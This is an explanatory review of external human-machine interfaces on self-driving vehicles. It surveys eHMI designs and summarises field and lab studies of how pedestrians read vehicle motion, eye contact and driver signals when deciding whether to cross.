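# External human-machine interfaces on self-driving vehicles: what they are and why pedestrians may need them

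## What an external interface is and what it is for

An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a device on the outside of a vehicle that communicates with people around it. It may be a lamp, a screen, a projector or a loudspeaker. Researchers and carmakers have developed such devices mainly for self-driving vehicles, which may have no driver to wave a pedestrian across the road.

Suppose a pedestrian reaches a crossing with no traffic light. A car is 40 metres away, approaching at 30 km/h, and at that speed will arrive in just under five seconds. The pedestrian checks whether it is slowing, then looks through the windscreen for the driver, but the driver's seat is empty. The pedestrian can still learn much of what they want to know from the car's speed, braking, distance and position on the road. These are motion cues, information that a pedestrian reads from the vehicle's movement, and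 the research literature calls them implicit communication. But the driver's explicit signals are missing. An explicit signal is an act or device whose only purpose is to communicate, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or an external human-machine interface (eHMI). Braking is implicit because it slows the car as well as informing the pedestrian.

Self-driving vehicles still give some explicit signals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report on the first worldwide regulations for such vehicles, lists signalling among the tasks that the automated system takes over, along with steering, accelerating and decelerating. The indicators will therefore still flash before a turn. But indicators show a change of direction and ordinary brake lights face backwards, so neither helps a pedestrian in front of the car judge whether it will stop. *Importance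 of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) treats the eHMI as a new explicit channel for this case, in which the vehicle and pedestrian have to negotiate without the driver's involvement.

### When nobody has to watch the road

Only some cars with automated features raise the problem. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary, defines six levels of automation, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Up to Level 2, a human driver must watch the road, however much the car helps. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software. While it is on, it does all the driving and nobody is expected to watch the road. At Level 3 someone must still be ready to take over on request, but Levels 4 and 5 don't require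 this.

*eHMI* (Carmona, Guindel and colleagues, 2021), a review with design guidelines, also counts a car as self-driving from Level 3, and notes that at this level the person inside may be texting or making phone calls. For a pedestrian this is arguably harder to interpret than an empty seat, because someone looking at a phone behind the wheel could be a careless driver or the passenger of a car that detected the pedestrian some time ago. The pedestrian can't tell which from the make of car, because SAE's levels apply to whichever feature is on at the time. The owner may drive a car down one street and the ADS may drive it down the next. *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025), from the international standards organisation ISO, does not address this ambiguity, because it covers only single-mode vehicles at Levels 4 and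 5, which are built for the ADS alone to drive.

### Four kinds of content

An eHMI can convey that the car is driving itself, that it has detected someone, what it is about to do, or what the pedestrian should do. A pedestrian can use each kind of message for a different purpose.

The simplest message is automation status. An ADS marker lamp, usually blue-green, shows only that the ADS is in control. A pedestrian who sees it has a reason to stop looking for a driver's gaze, but can't tell from it whether the car will stop. A detection message shows that the car has detected a pedestrian. Some designs do this with a point of light that moves along the car's body to follow a person walking past. The car may still have priority over a pedestrian it has detected at the kerb, and keep going. An intention message shows the car's next manoeuvre, above all yielding, which means slowing or stopping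 to let another road user go first. All these are vehicle-state messages, which researchers call allocentric because their subject is the vehicle. Instruction messages, such as "walk" or "do not cross", are called egocentric, since they are about what the pedestrian should do.

*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review of models of pedestrian behaviour, relays a similar list for design teams: automation status, next manoeuvres, perception of the surroundings and, instead of instructions, "cooperation capabilities". The review also reports the view that a vehicle should communicate only its intentions.

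*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how designers have chosen among these contents. It classifies 70 eHMI concepts from before June 2019, drawn from academic papers, patents, carmakers' show cars and informal designs, along 18 dimensions. Some dimensions are physical, such as colour and placement, and others concern how the concept would work in traffic, such as how many people it can address at once. In negotiations over who goes first, 39 of the 70 concepts conveyed the vehicle's intention, and 29% gave advice or instructions, in some cases alongside the intention. Sixteen indicated automation status separately. Yielding was by far the most common state to announce, with 45 concepts, while 20 announced that the car was about to start moving again. That second number seems low, since a slow walker halfway across the road has good reason to want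 this message.

The distinction between telling pedestrians what the vehicle is doing and telling them what to do is less firm than the definitions suggest. Dey and colleagues point out that a pedestrian may take a message about yielding to mean that the car is asking them to cross. They therefore counted a message as advice only where the design contained an obvious instruction. This is a sensible rule for sorting designs, but it reflects what the designer wrote, and a pedestrian may still take a lamp that signals stopping as an instruction to walk.

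### Four purposes

Carmona and colleagues hold that eHMIs must be fitted to improve road safety. The safety argument covers collisions in which a pedestrian misjudges what the vehicle will do, but not those caused by faults further back in the system. An automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the first known death of its kind. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) attributes the crash to technical and procedural causes, and it is hard to see how an eHMI could have helped with these. An eHMI can signal only what the ADS has already worked out, so it offers little to a person the sensors have missed.

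An eHMI can also aim to make traffic smoother. A pedestrian who understands early that a car is yielding can step out before it has stopped, which shortens the car's wait. But this saves time by having someone walk in front of a moving car because of a signal. Dey and colleagues found that designers concentrated on safety and user experience and had not yet addressed effects on efficiency, although the three often have to be traded off. They also cite a prediction that pedestrians will learn to take priority from automated cars with impunity, which could leave a car waiting a long time at a busy crossing. They suggest exploring an eHMI that shows how urgent the trip is for the person inside. None of the 70 concepts offered this, and it would raise privacy problems.

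An eHMI can also reassure pedestrians. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* measured participants' feelings of danger, trust and relief as well as their understanding and decisions, and all of these improved with an eHMI. Comfort is worth having for its own sake, and carmakers have an interest in public acceptance. But a pedestrian can feel at ease about a car that is not going to stop, so comfort is not evidence of safety.

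Finally, an eHMI can serve purposes unrelated to crossing the road, such as helping a passenger find the right taxi among several identical ones. Researchers have paid little attention to this use (Tran and colleagues found five papers on people hailing or boarding a vehicle), but it matters to companies that run taxi fleets. It also complicates the other purposes, because everyone else on the pavement can see a roof sign meant for a waiting passenger.

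### The range of designs

Tran and colleagues conducted a broad survey of eHMI research. In July 2025 they searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar and found 2,400 records. Removing duplicates left 1,961, and screening left 512. They then added 108 papers from the reference lists of earlier reviews, for a total of 620. Of these, 563 are mainly about eHMIs and 57 discuss them only in passing. The counts below show which physical forms researchers have studied.

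| Form | What it includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light bands, marker lamps, front brake lights, lit outlines | 163 |
| Display | Screens and panels on the vehicle's surface | 153 |
| Human-like features | Animated eyes, faces, emotional expressions | 47 |
| Sound | Electronic sounds, alone or alongside a visual signal | 44 |
| Projection | Paths or zebra stripes cast onto the road | 37 |
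| Worn or carried devices | Augmented-reality displays, phones, clothing | 27 |
| Roadside equipment | Smart poles, displays in kerbstones | 15 |
| Whole-system designs | Linked displays inside and outside the vehicle | 13 |
| Moving parts | Mechanical arms, changes of shape | 7 |

A light band (top row) is a strip of lamps on the vehicle that conveys a message through its colour or movement. The figures measure how much attention each form has had, not how well it works. Tran and colleagues decided against pooling the studies' results statistically because experimenters had used the same names for different measures and had worked in settings ranging from virtual reality to public roads.

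Very few papers on eHMIs appeared before 2017. Output rose sharply in 2018 and then held at roughly 90 to 100 papers a year from 2019 to 2024. Research has focused mainly on pedestrians, who are the road users in 424 papers, compared with 73 for drivers and 51 for cyclists. There are a further 152 mentions of broad groups such as "vulnerable road users". The vehicle is usually a passenger car (407 papers). Only ten papers cover places where automated vehicles are already on the road.

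Where the research was done may matter. Of the papers reviewed, 173 have first authors based in Germany, 82 in the United States and 44 in China. But the countries with large numbers of driverless taxis are the United States and China, which had about 8,000 between them by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Many participants in these experiments had probably never encountered a driverless car. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this especially limits what they know about companies' work in China.

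Designs counted under the same form still have little in common, as the 70 concepts examined by Dey and colleagues show. The most common pattern was a simple light bar, which appeared in 25 concepts, followed by text in 14 and traffic symbols in 13. Among the 59 concepts whose colours they could identify, white was the most common at 37%, while green, turquoise, red and blue each appeared in 25% to 30%. Twenty concepts put the message on the windscreen, and others used the bumper, roof, grille or bonnet. Most could show between one and seven distinct messages, and one could show twenty. Learning one of these schemes would have given a pedestrian little help in understanding another.

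Most concepts (47 of the 70) broadcast their message to anyone in view. Only nine told a particular person unambiguously that it was safe to proceed. According to Dey and colleagues, the more precisely a design addresses one person, the fewer people it can usually serve at once. Only 20 of the concepts came with an evaluation. Every evaluation used a single automated vehicle and a single other road user, mostly by day and in good weather, so none covered a busy street.

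### Signals for people and signals for machines

An eHMI differs from a radio link in that it sends signals for people to see or hear. Engineers are also developing vehicle-to-everything (V2X) systems, in which cars exchange digital messages by radio with one another, with roadside equipment and with phones. The receiving device may pass a message on or act on it without any person noticing. Dey and colleagues separated the network side of the subject from the human-factors side and confined their taxonomy to the latter.

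A car can also send a radio message that appears on the screen of a pedestrian's phone or wearable device. Both surveys include such designs, but the definition used here covers only devices on the outside of the vehicle. The distinction is practical, because phone and wearable designs serve only people who carry the right equipment, while a lamp on the car can serve anyone who sees it and has some idea of what it means.

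### Need and safety

*External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) sets out arguments for and against eHMIs. Critics argue that pedestrians already rely on the vehicle's motion, so eHMIs are unnecessary, and that another signal competes for limited attention. Supporters say that people want the signals, and that a signal can replace eye contact and correct a misreading of the car's motion. Tran and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the debate as a yes-or-no question, and would instead ask when an eHMI is necessary, for whom, and in what form.

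Whether pedestrians need an eHMI is a separate question from whether it makes them safer. They might manage well without one and still cross a little more safely with it, or they might badly want one and be worse off for trusting it. Evidence on need has to come from how people cross now and what they do when the driver is missing, while evidence on safety has to include cases where the signal is wrong or the pedestrian misreads it. The test method also matters. Tran and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review by Rouchitsas and Alm, report that virtual-reality experiments tend to give clear results in favour of eHMIs. Results are more mixed from physical prototypes and from hidden-driver studies, in which a concealed or disguised person drives a car that looks driverless.

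## How pedestrians and human drivers settle who goes first

When a human-driven car is 40 metres from a crossing and approaching at 30 km/h, the driver and a pedestrian at the kerb usually settle who goes first without any explicit signal.

### An ordinary crossing

The pedestrian starts by looking at the approaching car. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing To Cross*, studied 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour on video from cameras behind car windscreens. Where there was no traffic signal, people looked before crossing in more than 90% of cases. They typically looked for a second or more, but gave a quicker glance when the car was far away, barely moving or already stopped. By looking, the pedestrian learns how far away the car is and roughly how fast it is coming. An attentive driver sees that someone at the kerb has turned towards the road and may want to cross.

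The pedestrian then judges the gap, meaning the time left before the car arrives if it keeps its present speed. If the gap is long enough, the pedestrian crosses and the driver doesn't have to do anything. In about one in ten of the crossings that Rasouli and colleagues analysed, the pedestrian started without looking. In more than half of those, the car was over ten seconds away or already stopping. Nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away.

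If the gap is too short, the pedestrian waits and watches for the car to slow. The driver then has to guess whether the pedestrian means to cross, which is harder than predicting what a car will do. Rasouli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmidt and Färber in which participants could not judge a pedestrian's intention from their path alone, which suggests that posture and movements of the legs and head matter too. *On-site observation of driver-pedestrian interaction at zebra crossings* (Sucha, 2014) modelled drivers' decisions at four crossings in the Czech city of Olomouc. The odds of a driver yielding were about 65% lower when the pedestrian waited more than half a metre back from the kerb, and nearly three times as high for a group.

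When the car does slow, the pedestrian has good evidence, but not proof, that the driver is yielding. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 200 vehicles at a junction in Leeds, 59 slowed for the pedestrian being observed and 116 slowed for other vehicles. A pedestrian who can't tell why a car is slowing may look through the windscreen for the driver's face, hoping to learn whether the driver has seen them.

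Finally, the pedestrian steps out, which shows the driver that they have committed to crossing. A driver who had only slowed slightly now has to brake properly. Pedestrians often keep checking after their first look, and Rasouli and colleagues counted 125 of these further looks and glances.

In practice, pedestrians skip or reorder these steps. Rasouli and colleagues found more than 100 different sequences of actions, and the two most common (stand, look, cross; and cross, then look) accounted for only half of the completed crossings. One woman in a car park walked out without looking, turned to check, saw the driver giving way and carried on.

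### How often people signal

In the most systematic count, Lee and colleagues studied six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens where pedestrians cross without traffic lights. In November and December 2017, one observer watched the pedestrian while another watched the driver. They made 989 observations and kept the 701 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. No driver sounded the horn, and only two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. The driver figure is less certain because the observers had usable data on drivers' hands for only 475 of the 701 interactions, and for none at one of the Munich sites.

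Between December 2013 and March 2014, Sucha's team studied zebra crossings in Olomouc where average speeds were about 30 km/h. In their 1,584 observations, 61% of drivers did not communicate explicitly with the pedestrian, 34% made eye contact and 5% waved. Lee and colleagues found almost the same rate of waving, but reported much less communication overall because they did not count eye contact.

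Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded video of busy traffic where people had to negotiate efficiently. They describe explicit communication as "rare to non-existent". About 4% of pedestrians gestured to a driver, and no driver gestured to a pedestrian.

| Study | Setting | Looking | Gestures and flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 701 interactions in Leeds, Munich and Athens | 89% of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle or driver | About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians gestured; under 1% of drivers flashed |
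| Sucha | 1,584 observations in Olomouc | 84% of pedestrians "searching for eye contact"; 34% of drivers made it | 5% of drivers and 4% of pedestrians waved |
| Rasouli and colleagues | 654 samples, mostly from Kremenchuk, Ukraine | Over 90% of pedestrians looked before crossing | 24 nods or hand gestures by pedestrians; no data on drivers |
| Dey and Terken | Video of busy traffic | Eye contact played no major role | 4% of pedestrians and no drivers gestured |

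In roughly 19 encounters out of 20, the driver gives no wave or flash, and who goes first depends on how the vehicle moves. Often the car goes first. At the Leeds junction, where drivers had priority, 76% of vehicles passed the pedestrian. At a zebra crossing in Munich, only 14% did, and about three-quarters slowed. The low rate of signalling therefore doesn't show how smoothly people cooperate, since a pedestrian who waits for a stream of cars to pass doesn't need signals either.

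Pedestrians' accounts mostly agree with the counts. Sucha's team asked 290 people what they considered when deciding whether to wait or step out. Speed came up in 197 answers and distance in 164, but signs from the driver in only 67. Lee and colleagues questioned people who had just crossed, 144 in all. In Leeds and Athens, pedestrians relied much more on the vehicle than on the driver, and about half said they had used no information from the driver. The 14 people questioned in Munich showed no clear difference, but that sample is too small to establish much.

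### What counts as eye contact

The figures for looking are very similar across the studies in the table, but the researchers interpreted the behaviour differently. When a pedestrian turned their head towards an approaching car, Lee and colleagues recorded it as looking towards the vehicle or driver, and Sucha as searching for eye contact. Rasouli and colleagues treated it as non-verbal communication of an intention to cross, which is how they could report communication in more than 90% of cases.

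Pedestrians have to turn their heads towards a car to see whether it is coming, so a head turn doesn't show that they were looking for the driver's eyes. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes looking to communicate from looking to see. An observer on the pavement usually can't tell which is happening. Lee and colleagues began with a category for pedestrians who "clearly made eye contact" but dropped it after a week of pilot observations because they could not establish eye contact with certainty.

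The label matters when interpreting Sucha's figures. Eye contact takes two people, so if 34% of drivers made it, it can't have occurred in more than about a third of encounters, regardless of what the 84% of pedestrians were searching for. Even the 34% depends on an observer's judgement of where a driver behind glass was looking. *From sight to insight*, a doctoral thesis (Onkhar, 2025), describes a stricter method in which the driver and the pedestrian both wear eye-trackers, the two recordings are synchronised, and eye contact means that each is looking within 4 degrees of the other. None of the four street studies used a comparable method.

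Gestures are easier to see, but the choice of denominator can also inflate their reported frequency. Rasouli and colleagues report nods and hand gestures in 15% of cases. This appears to mean 24 of the 162 responses they coded, which also included stopping, slowing down and speeding up. Those 24 would be under 4% of all 654 samples, close to the figures in the other studies.

### Can a pedestrian see the driver's eyes?

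Many people believe they use eye contact with drivers when they cross, and road authorities encourage this. Lee and colleagues quote official advice from California, Arizona and Alberta telling pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. When AlAdawy and colleagues surveyed 357 people online, 66% said they tried to make eye contact at a crossing without lights, and 79% believed pedestrians could see through a windscreen well enough to make eye contact.

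AlAdawy and colleagues tested this belief. They photographed a Lincoln saloon from adult eye height at six distances between 5 and 30 metres and in nine kinds of light, including shade, glare, sunset and night. One group of about 180 people had to say whether there was a driver in the car. Another group of the same size had to say whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera. Both groups could also answer that they couldn't see.

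At 5 metres, 60% of the answers about gaze were "can't see", and at 15 metres 91% were. The driver as a whole was easier to make out, but about 60% of answers at 10 metres and 90% at 25 metres were still "can't see". Definite answers about gaze were right only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. After the test, the share of people who believed pedestrians could see through windscreens fell from 79% to 53%.

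These figures probably understate somewhat how visible drivers are. The participants looked at still photographs on their own screens, while a pedestrian at the kerb sees a moving car and may notice the driver's head turn. The figures also give night and glare as much weight as ordinary daylight. But the distances would have to be wrong by a large factor for eye contact to help pedestrians judge a gap. A car approaching at 30 km/h takes three seconds to get from 40 metres away to 15 metres away, and reaches the pedestrian less than two seconds later. By the time the driver's eyes might become visible, it is too late to start crossing comfortably unless the car is slowing.

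AlAdawy and colleagues go further and conclude that at 25 mph (40 km/h), more than 99% of pedestrians would start crossing before they could see the driver. They inferred this from their visibility results and another team's data on the gaps pedestrians accept, without observing any crossings. The inference works only for pedestrians who cross in a gap in traffic. Those who wait for the car to yield decide later, when it is closer and slower. In Olomouc, 46% of pedestrians waited until cars stopped and another 18% until they slowed. These pedestrians may well see the driver before they step out.

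Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, tested what eye contact adds at this stage. They showed 1,835 people animated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h and asked them to hold down a key while they felt safe to cross. In most of the videos, the car braked, stood still for about five seconds and drove off. The moment when the driver turned to look at the viewer varied between videos, and in some the driver never did.

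If the driver began looking at people as the car started to brake, 50% of responses showed them feeling safe by the time it stopped, compared with 31% if the driver had not yet looked. Eye contact had little effect while the car was still far away or when it didn't slow down. A driver who looked away once the car had stopped made people feel less safe than one who had never looked. If the driver kept looking at them while pulling away, people were slower to release the key, so eye contact could delay their reaction to the car moving again.

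The size of the effect is hard to generalize to a real street. Onkhar and colleagues drew attention to the driver's face by zooming in on the car, telling participants that some drivers would make eye contact, and titling the task "Eye contact in traffic". Participants also pressed a key instead of stepping into the road. The timing of the effect is still believable, because eye contact mattered after braking had begun, when the pedestrian already had a reason to think the car would yield and wanted to be sure.

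### Does a stare make the driver stop?

A pedestrian's gaze can also affect what the driver does. It might do so even when the pedestrian cannot see the driver's eyes.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a 2015 experiment in which Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier tested whether drivers stop more often for pedestrians who look at them. Two men and two women, all students, waited at four pedestrian crossings. On some trials the student looked at the approaching driver's face until the car stopped or went past, and on others the student looked just above the driver's head. The team recorded 2,560 drivers. *Conditions that influence drivers' yielding behaviour*, by Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, reports that 67.7% stopped when the student stared and 55.1% when the student didn't. Drivers may have taken the stare as a silent order to stop, or felt a brief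 personal connection that made them more obliging, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi got a different result from 960 staged crossings at two sites, reported in *An Experimental Study of Driver and Pedestrian Interaction during the Crossing Conflict* (1975). Bourquin and colleagues quote their conclusion that drivers went more slowly when the pedestrian did not look at the car. Onkhar and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite result, but the quoted wording is clear. The results may differ from Guéguen's because of what the pedestrians were doing. Guéguen's students stood and waited, so their stare was a request that the driver could refuse. The pedestrians in the 1975 experiment started to cross, apparently absorbed in a wallet or a paper, so drivers couldn't count on them to stop.

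Bourquin and colleagues ran trials in Kalamazoo, Michigan, to find out what blind pedestrians should do. An experimenter with a white cane stood at two junctions with traffic lights and at a roundabout. Whether he turned his head towards the cars made no significant difference to yielding, but with 20 trials per condition at the junctions, the team could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in France. In Olomouc, a pedestrian's eye contact did not significantly predict whether the driver would yield after Sucha allowed for speed, traffic and other factors, although the estimate was in the direction of more yielding. Looking at drivers from the kerb probably helps a little at some crossings, but it is not reliable enough to depend on. In earlier work, Bourquin's team found that drivers waiting to turn right yielded at high rates to more active signals, such as a raised palm or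 a single step into the road while swinging the cane.

Removing the driver affects the two directions of eye contact differently. If pedestrians can rarely see a driver's gaze from far enough away to use it in judging a gap, they lose little when the seat is empty, as AlAdawy and colleagues conclude. They may still lose reassurance at close range, which an eHMI could try to provide. A pedestrian's stare can also make a human driver feel obliged to yield, but a driverless car has no driver to influence in this way. An eHMI can't restore this influence, because it only sends signals outwards. The ADS would have to detect that a pedestrian is facing the car, and its designers would have to decide that this is a reason to yield. An eHMI could then show the pedestrian whether the car is yielding.

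### What drivers' signals are for

When Sucha's team asked 476 pedestrians how they knew a driver would let them cross, the most common single sign was that the car slowed or stopped. Pedestrians also mentioned gestures, eye contact and flashing lights, and most relied on a combination of signs.

Explicit signals seem more useful when a car's motion doesn't make clear who will go first. AlAdawy and colleagues report Dey and Terken's view that pedestrians look for eye contact mainly when a car behaves differently from what they expected. In a typical case, a car slows but the pedestrian, unsure whom it is slowing for, stays put, and each waits for the other. A driver's wave can end this by showing that the driver has seen this particular person, that the car will wait, and that the pedestrian should go. Rasouli and colleagues also saw pedestrians at the kerb wave on cars that had slowed or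 stopped.

The evidence that signals help in deadlocks is weaker than the evidence that signals are rare, because none of the four teams counted deadlocks separately. Lee and colleagues chose roads with a 50 km/h limit, and they warn that explicit communication may be more common on slower streets, at short distances and in deadlocks. Signals could occur in only 4% of all encounters and still be much more common in the few where people get stuck.

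People also signal out of courtesy. Rasouli and colleagues found that pedestrians usually nodded or gestured after the driver had acted, often to express thanks or acknowledgement. A few pedestrians in Olomouc also thanked the driver. There is less direct evidence of what drivers mean by their gestures, but Tran and colleagues credit drivers' eye contact and gestures with supporting familiarity, acceptance and trust. Onkhar's thesis concludes that eye contact is not essential for crossing but is a "should-have", because it makes people feel safer and more willing to cross.

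A driver's wave is also meant for one person, whereas most of the eHMI concepts in Dey and colleagues' taxonomy broadcast to everyone in view. A pedestrian can usually see the wave only when the car is close.

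## What pedestrians expect from a car with no driver

Pedestrians can't use eye contact to get a driverless car to stop, but they may still want it to acknowledge them. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) suggests that people about to step in front of a car like a sign that it has detected them. The case for replacing a driver's eye contact with an eHMI rests partly on the same assumption.

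Saying that pedestrians "expect" an acknowledgement from a driverless car can mean that they like the idea, that they think a well-designed car would give one, or that they stay on the kerb until they get one. An acknowledgement is necessary for crossing only if they wait for it. Surveys mostly measure whether people like the idea, and researchers have to observe pedestrians to find out who waits.

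An acknowledgement is a message to one particular pedestrian that the car has detected them. Someone who likes a sign reading "walk" may want it for a reason other than being acknowledged.

### What people say in surveys

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective*, a questionnaire study in the journal Sensors, tested six kinds of eHMI on 90 people. The designs used text, a moving arrow, text with a symbol, a symbol alone, a tick and cross, or traffic lights, and had versions for "cross" and "do not cross". Of the participants, 65.1% agreed that external communication would have a positive effect on crossing decisions, and 68.5% would feel safer crossing if the eHMI was green, used text or a symbol, or moved. (Neither percentage gives a whole number of people out of 90, so the team probably pooled some answers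 or left some out.)

The 68.5% figure concerns the features an eHMI should have and doesn't show whether people could cross without one. None of the four features is an acknowledgement that the car has noticed the pedestrian. The participants were judging signs that told them to cross or not to cross, and those who felt safer may have wanted something like a traffic light on the car, which is useful to a pedestrian who doesn't care whether anyone has noticed them.

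De Winter and Dodou report a clearer comparison from a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which 28 people ranked four eHMIs and a car without one. Of these, 23 ranked the car without an eHMI last. This shows a preference for eHMIs, at least among people who had just tried the alternatives, but participants had to give up nothing to get the extra information.

*Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes a Swedish team's field experiment that compared a manually driven car with a simulated automated one in realistic traffic. The team used a right-hand-drive car with a dummy steering wheel on the left, so that the person who appeared to be driving could do something else. Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues published the full account in 2017. Many participants said they would not cross in front of a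 driverless vehicle because nothing confirmed that it had detected them. Most were willing to cross when the driver made eye contact.

This is direct evidence that pedestrians want acknowledgement, and the participants gave the reason themselves. But the comparison favoured the human driver, because the driver of the manual car actively sought eye contact with pedestrians. In Olomouc, observers recorded eye contact from only about a third of drivers. Participants who preferred the Swedish driver to the automated car might have had similar doubts about an ordinary driver who was looking elsewhere. They were also predicting what they would do, and most had never encountered an automated vehicle.

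Other surveys suggest the opposite. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians judge gaps between automated trucks, summarises an Australian online survey of 493 people about crossing in risky situations. Respondents were significantly more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and reported more trust and less perceived risk. They seem to have expected the car to stop whether or not it acknowledged them. That expectation could be more dangerous than wanting a nod, because the survey asked about situations in which crossing was already risky.

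People understandably disagree about a vehicle they have to imagine. *Pedestrians’ Interaction with eHMI-equipped Autonomous Vehicles* (Man, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies closely and found that they often relied on virtual reality and video, and that there was too little research on how familiarity with automated vehicles affects crossing. People who walk past driverless taxis every day could give quite different answers in a survey.

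### What people say after an encounter

People who have just encountered a driverless vehicle can describe what they expect from it with less guesswork. De Winter and Dodou describe a field study by Forke and colleagues in which pedestrians encountered an automated shuttle in mixed traffic. The shuttle's eHMI showed what it was going to do and that it had detected other road users. Afterwards, 17 participants called the external communication necessary, 8 called it helpful but not necessary, and 5 called it unnecessary.

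Of the same people, 16 said the eHMI had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, and 14 noticed no difference. So at least nine of the 25 who called external communication necessary or helpful had not found that it made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. They may have valued the reassurance, or thought that other people would need the signal. In a trial by Cefkin and colleagues in a busy urban setting, which de Winter and Dodou also describe, participants said they had not noticed the car's light strip, yet most liked the idea of having one.

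A two-day field study by Empa, a Swiss research institute, found more direct signs that pedestrians look for acknowledgement. The researchers filmed pedestrians' reactions to a driverless car and interviewed them afterwards. According to Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles*, the Empa researcher Miriam Elser noticed on the first day that many people looked for eye contact with someone in control of the car. Older people did this more and were more afraid of the technology, while younger people trusted it more or were barely impressed. The fear among older people suggests more than curiosity, but looking for a driver doesn't prove that someone needs one, since an empty seat is also odd.

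In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of answer from the same group, in a hidden-driver study at the University of Nottingham. The driver of a Nissan Leaf wore a costume that looked like a car seat, and a researcher sat visibly in the back like a taxi passenger. The car followed a route with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point, with either one of three eHMIs switched on or none. Researchers along the route invited people who had encountered the car to fill in a survey, and 64 did.

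Respondents named the piece of information that mattered most in their decision to cross, then said what else they would expect a future automated vehicle or its occupants to communicate. The table groups their answers.

| Information | Most important when deciding to cross (62 answers) | Expected from a future automated vehicle (35 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's speed, distance, position or behaviour | 50 (81%) | 10 (29%) |
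| Lights, a display or a text message | 10 (16%) | 8 (23%) |
| A gesture or hand signal | None | 9 (26%) |
| A sound | None | 5 (14%) |
| Eye contact with the driver | None | 3 (9%) |
| Other people's behaviour | 2 (3%) | None |

About 80% of the answers about the actual crossing were motion cues, but about 70% of the answers about future vehicles were explicit signals. Some of this contrast comes from the wording of the questions. Asking what "other" information a vehicle should "communicate" encourages people to think of something besides its speed, and mentioning occupants encourages them to think of gestures. Most of these people had also just seen a car with a display. Still, 12 of the 35 answers were requests for a gesture or eye contact, though nobody had named either as the main thing they used that day.

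Only 33 of the 64 respondents were sure that the car was driving itself, and another 20 were unsure. Large and colleagues combine these groups to get their figure of over 80%, which is reasonable for checking that few people saw through the costume but less helpful for learning what people want from a car they know is driverless.

### What people do when the driver seems to be missing

Researchers have hidden the driver and watched how pedestrians respond, because surveys can't show whether people who want an acknowledgement will cross without one. They usually tell people nothing in advance. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, the Cornell Tech team found that people who knew about the test expected to see something special, which hurt the results.

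Rothenbücher and colleagues introduced the method at Stanford University in the winter of 2015. They fitted a Volkswagen with a dummy roof sensor, radars, cameras and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", but no eHMI. The driver timed his approach to reach a car park exit, where pedestrians had priority, just as someone was about to cross. On one day he drove conservatively. On another he approached faster, stopped later and, from a full stop, briefly started forward again as the pedestrian was about to step out.

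Cameras recorded 67 people meeting the car, 49 at the car park and 18 at a traffic circle where the team was mainly filming cyclists. Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver, four weren't sure and two had not. Twenty-six thought the car was driving itself. Yet only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it. Both met the car on the day it restarted, and both looked for a driver to sort out the confusion.

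Some people slowed down or stopped briefly, particularly when the car restarted, though the team did not count these hesitations. One pedestrian described waiting to see what the car would do, starting to cross, and stopping again when it seemed about to move. Most people otherwise followed a normal path across the exit. The researchers judged this from the videos and did not film the same crossing with an ordinary driver for comparison, so they could have missed a small delay.

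In the interviews, 19 of the 22 people who answered a question about the car's behaviour said it did what they expected. Some were still uneasy and watched the car while crossing. One person annoyed by the car creeping forward said they would have been angrier with a human driver. Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that people managed surprisingly well without any acknowledgement. They suspect this is because pedestrians already have practice crossing when they can't see who is driving, such as at night.

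Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) did make the comparison with an ordinary car in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*. On a closed road, 24 participants faced the same kinds of encounter under five conditions: a traditional vehicle, a car with an attentive driver, a car whose driver was reading a newspaper, and two in which the driver was inattentive and the car had "self-driving" signs, either on the roof or on the bonnet and door. The person in the driver's seat was a decoy, while the passenger drove with a joystick. The car came from the left or the right and stopped in half of the 20 scenarios.

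The researchers measured each person's critical gap, the shortest gap in which they would start crossing. It should have been longer when the driver was reading if people needed an attentive driver, and shorter with an automated car if they assumed it would always yield. Neither the critical gap nor self-reported stress differed significantly between the vehicles. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and opposite reactions could have cancelled out.

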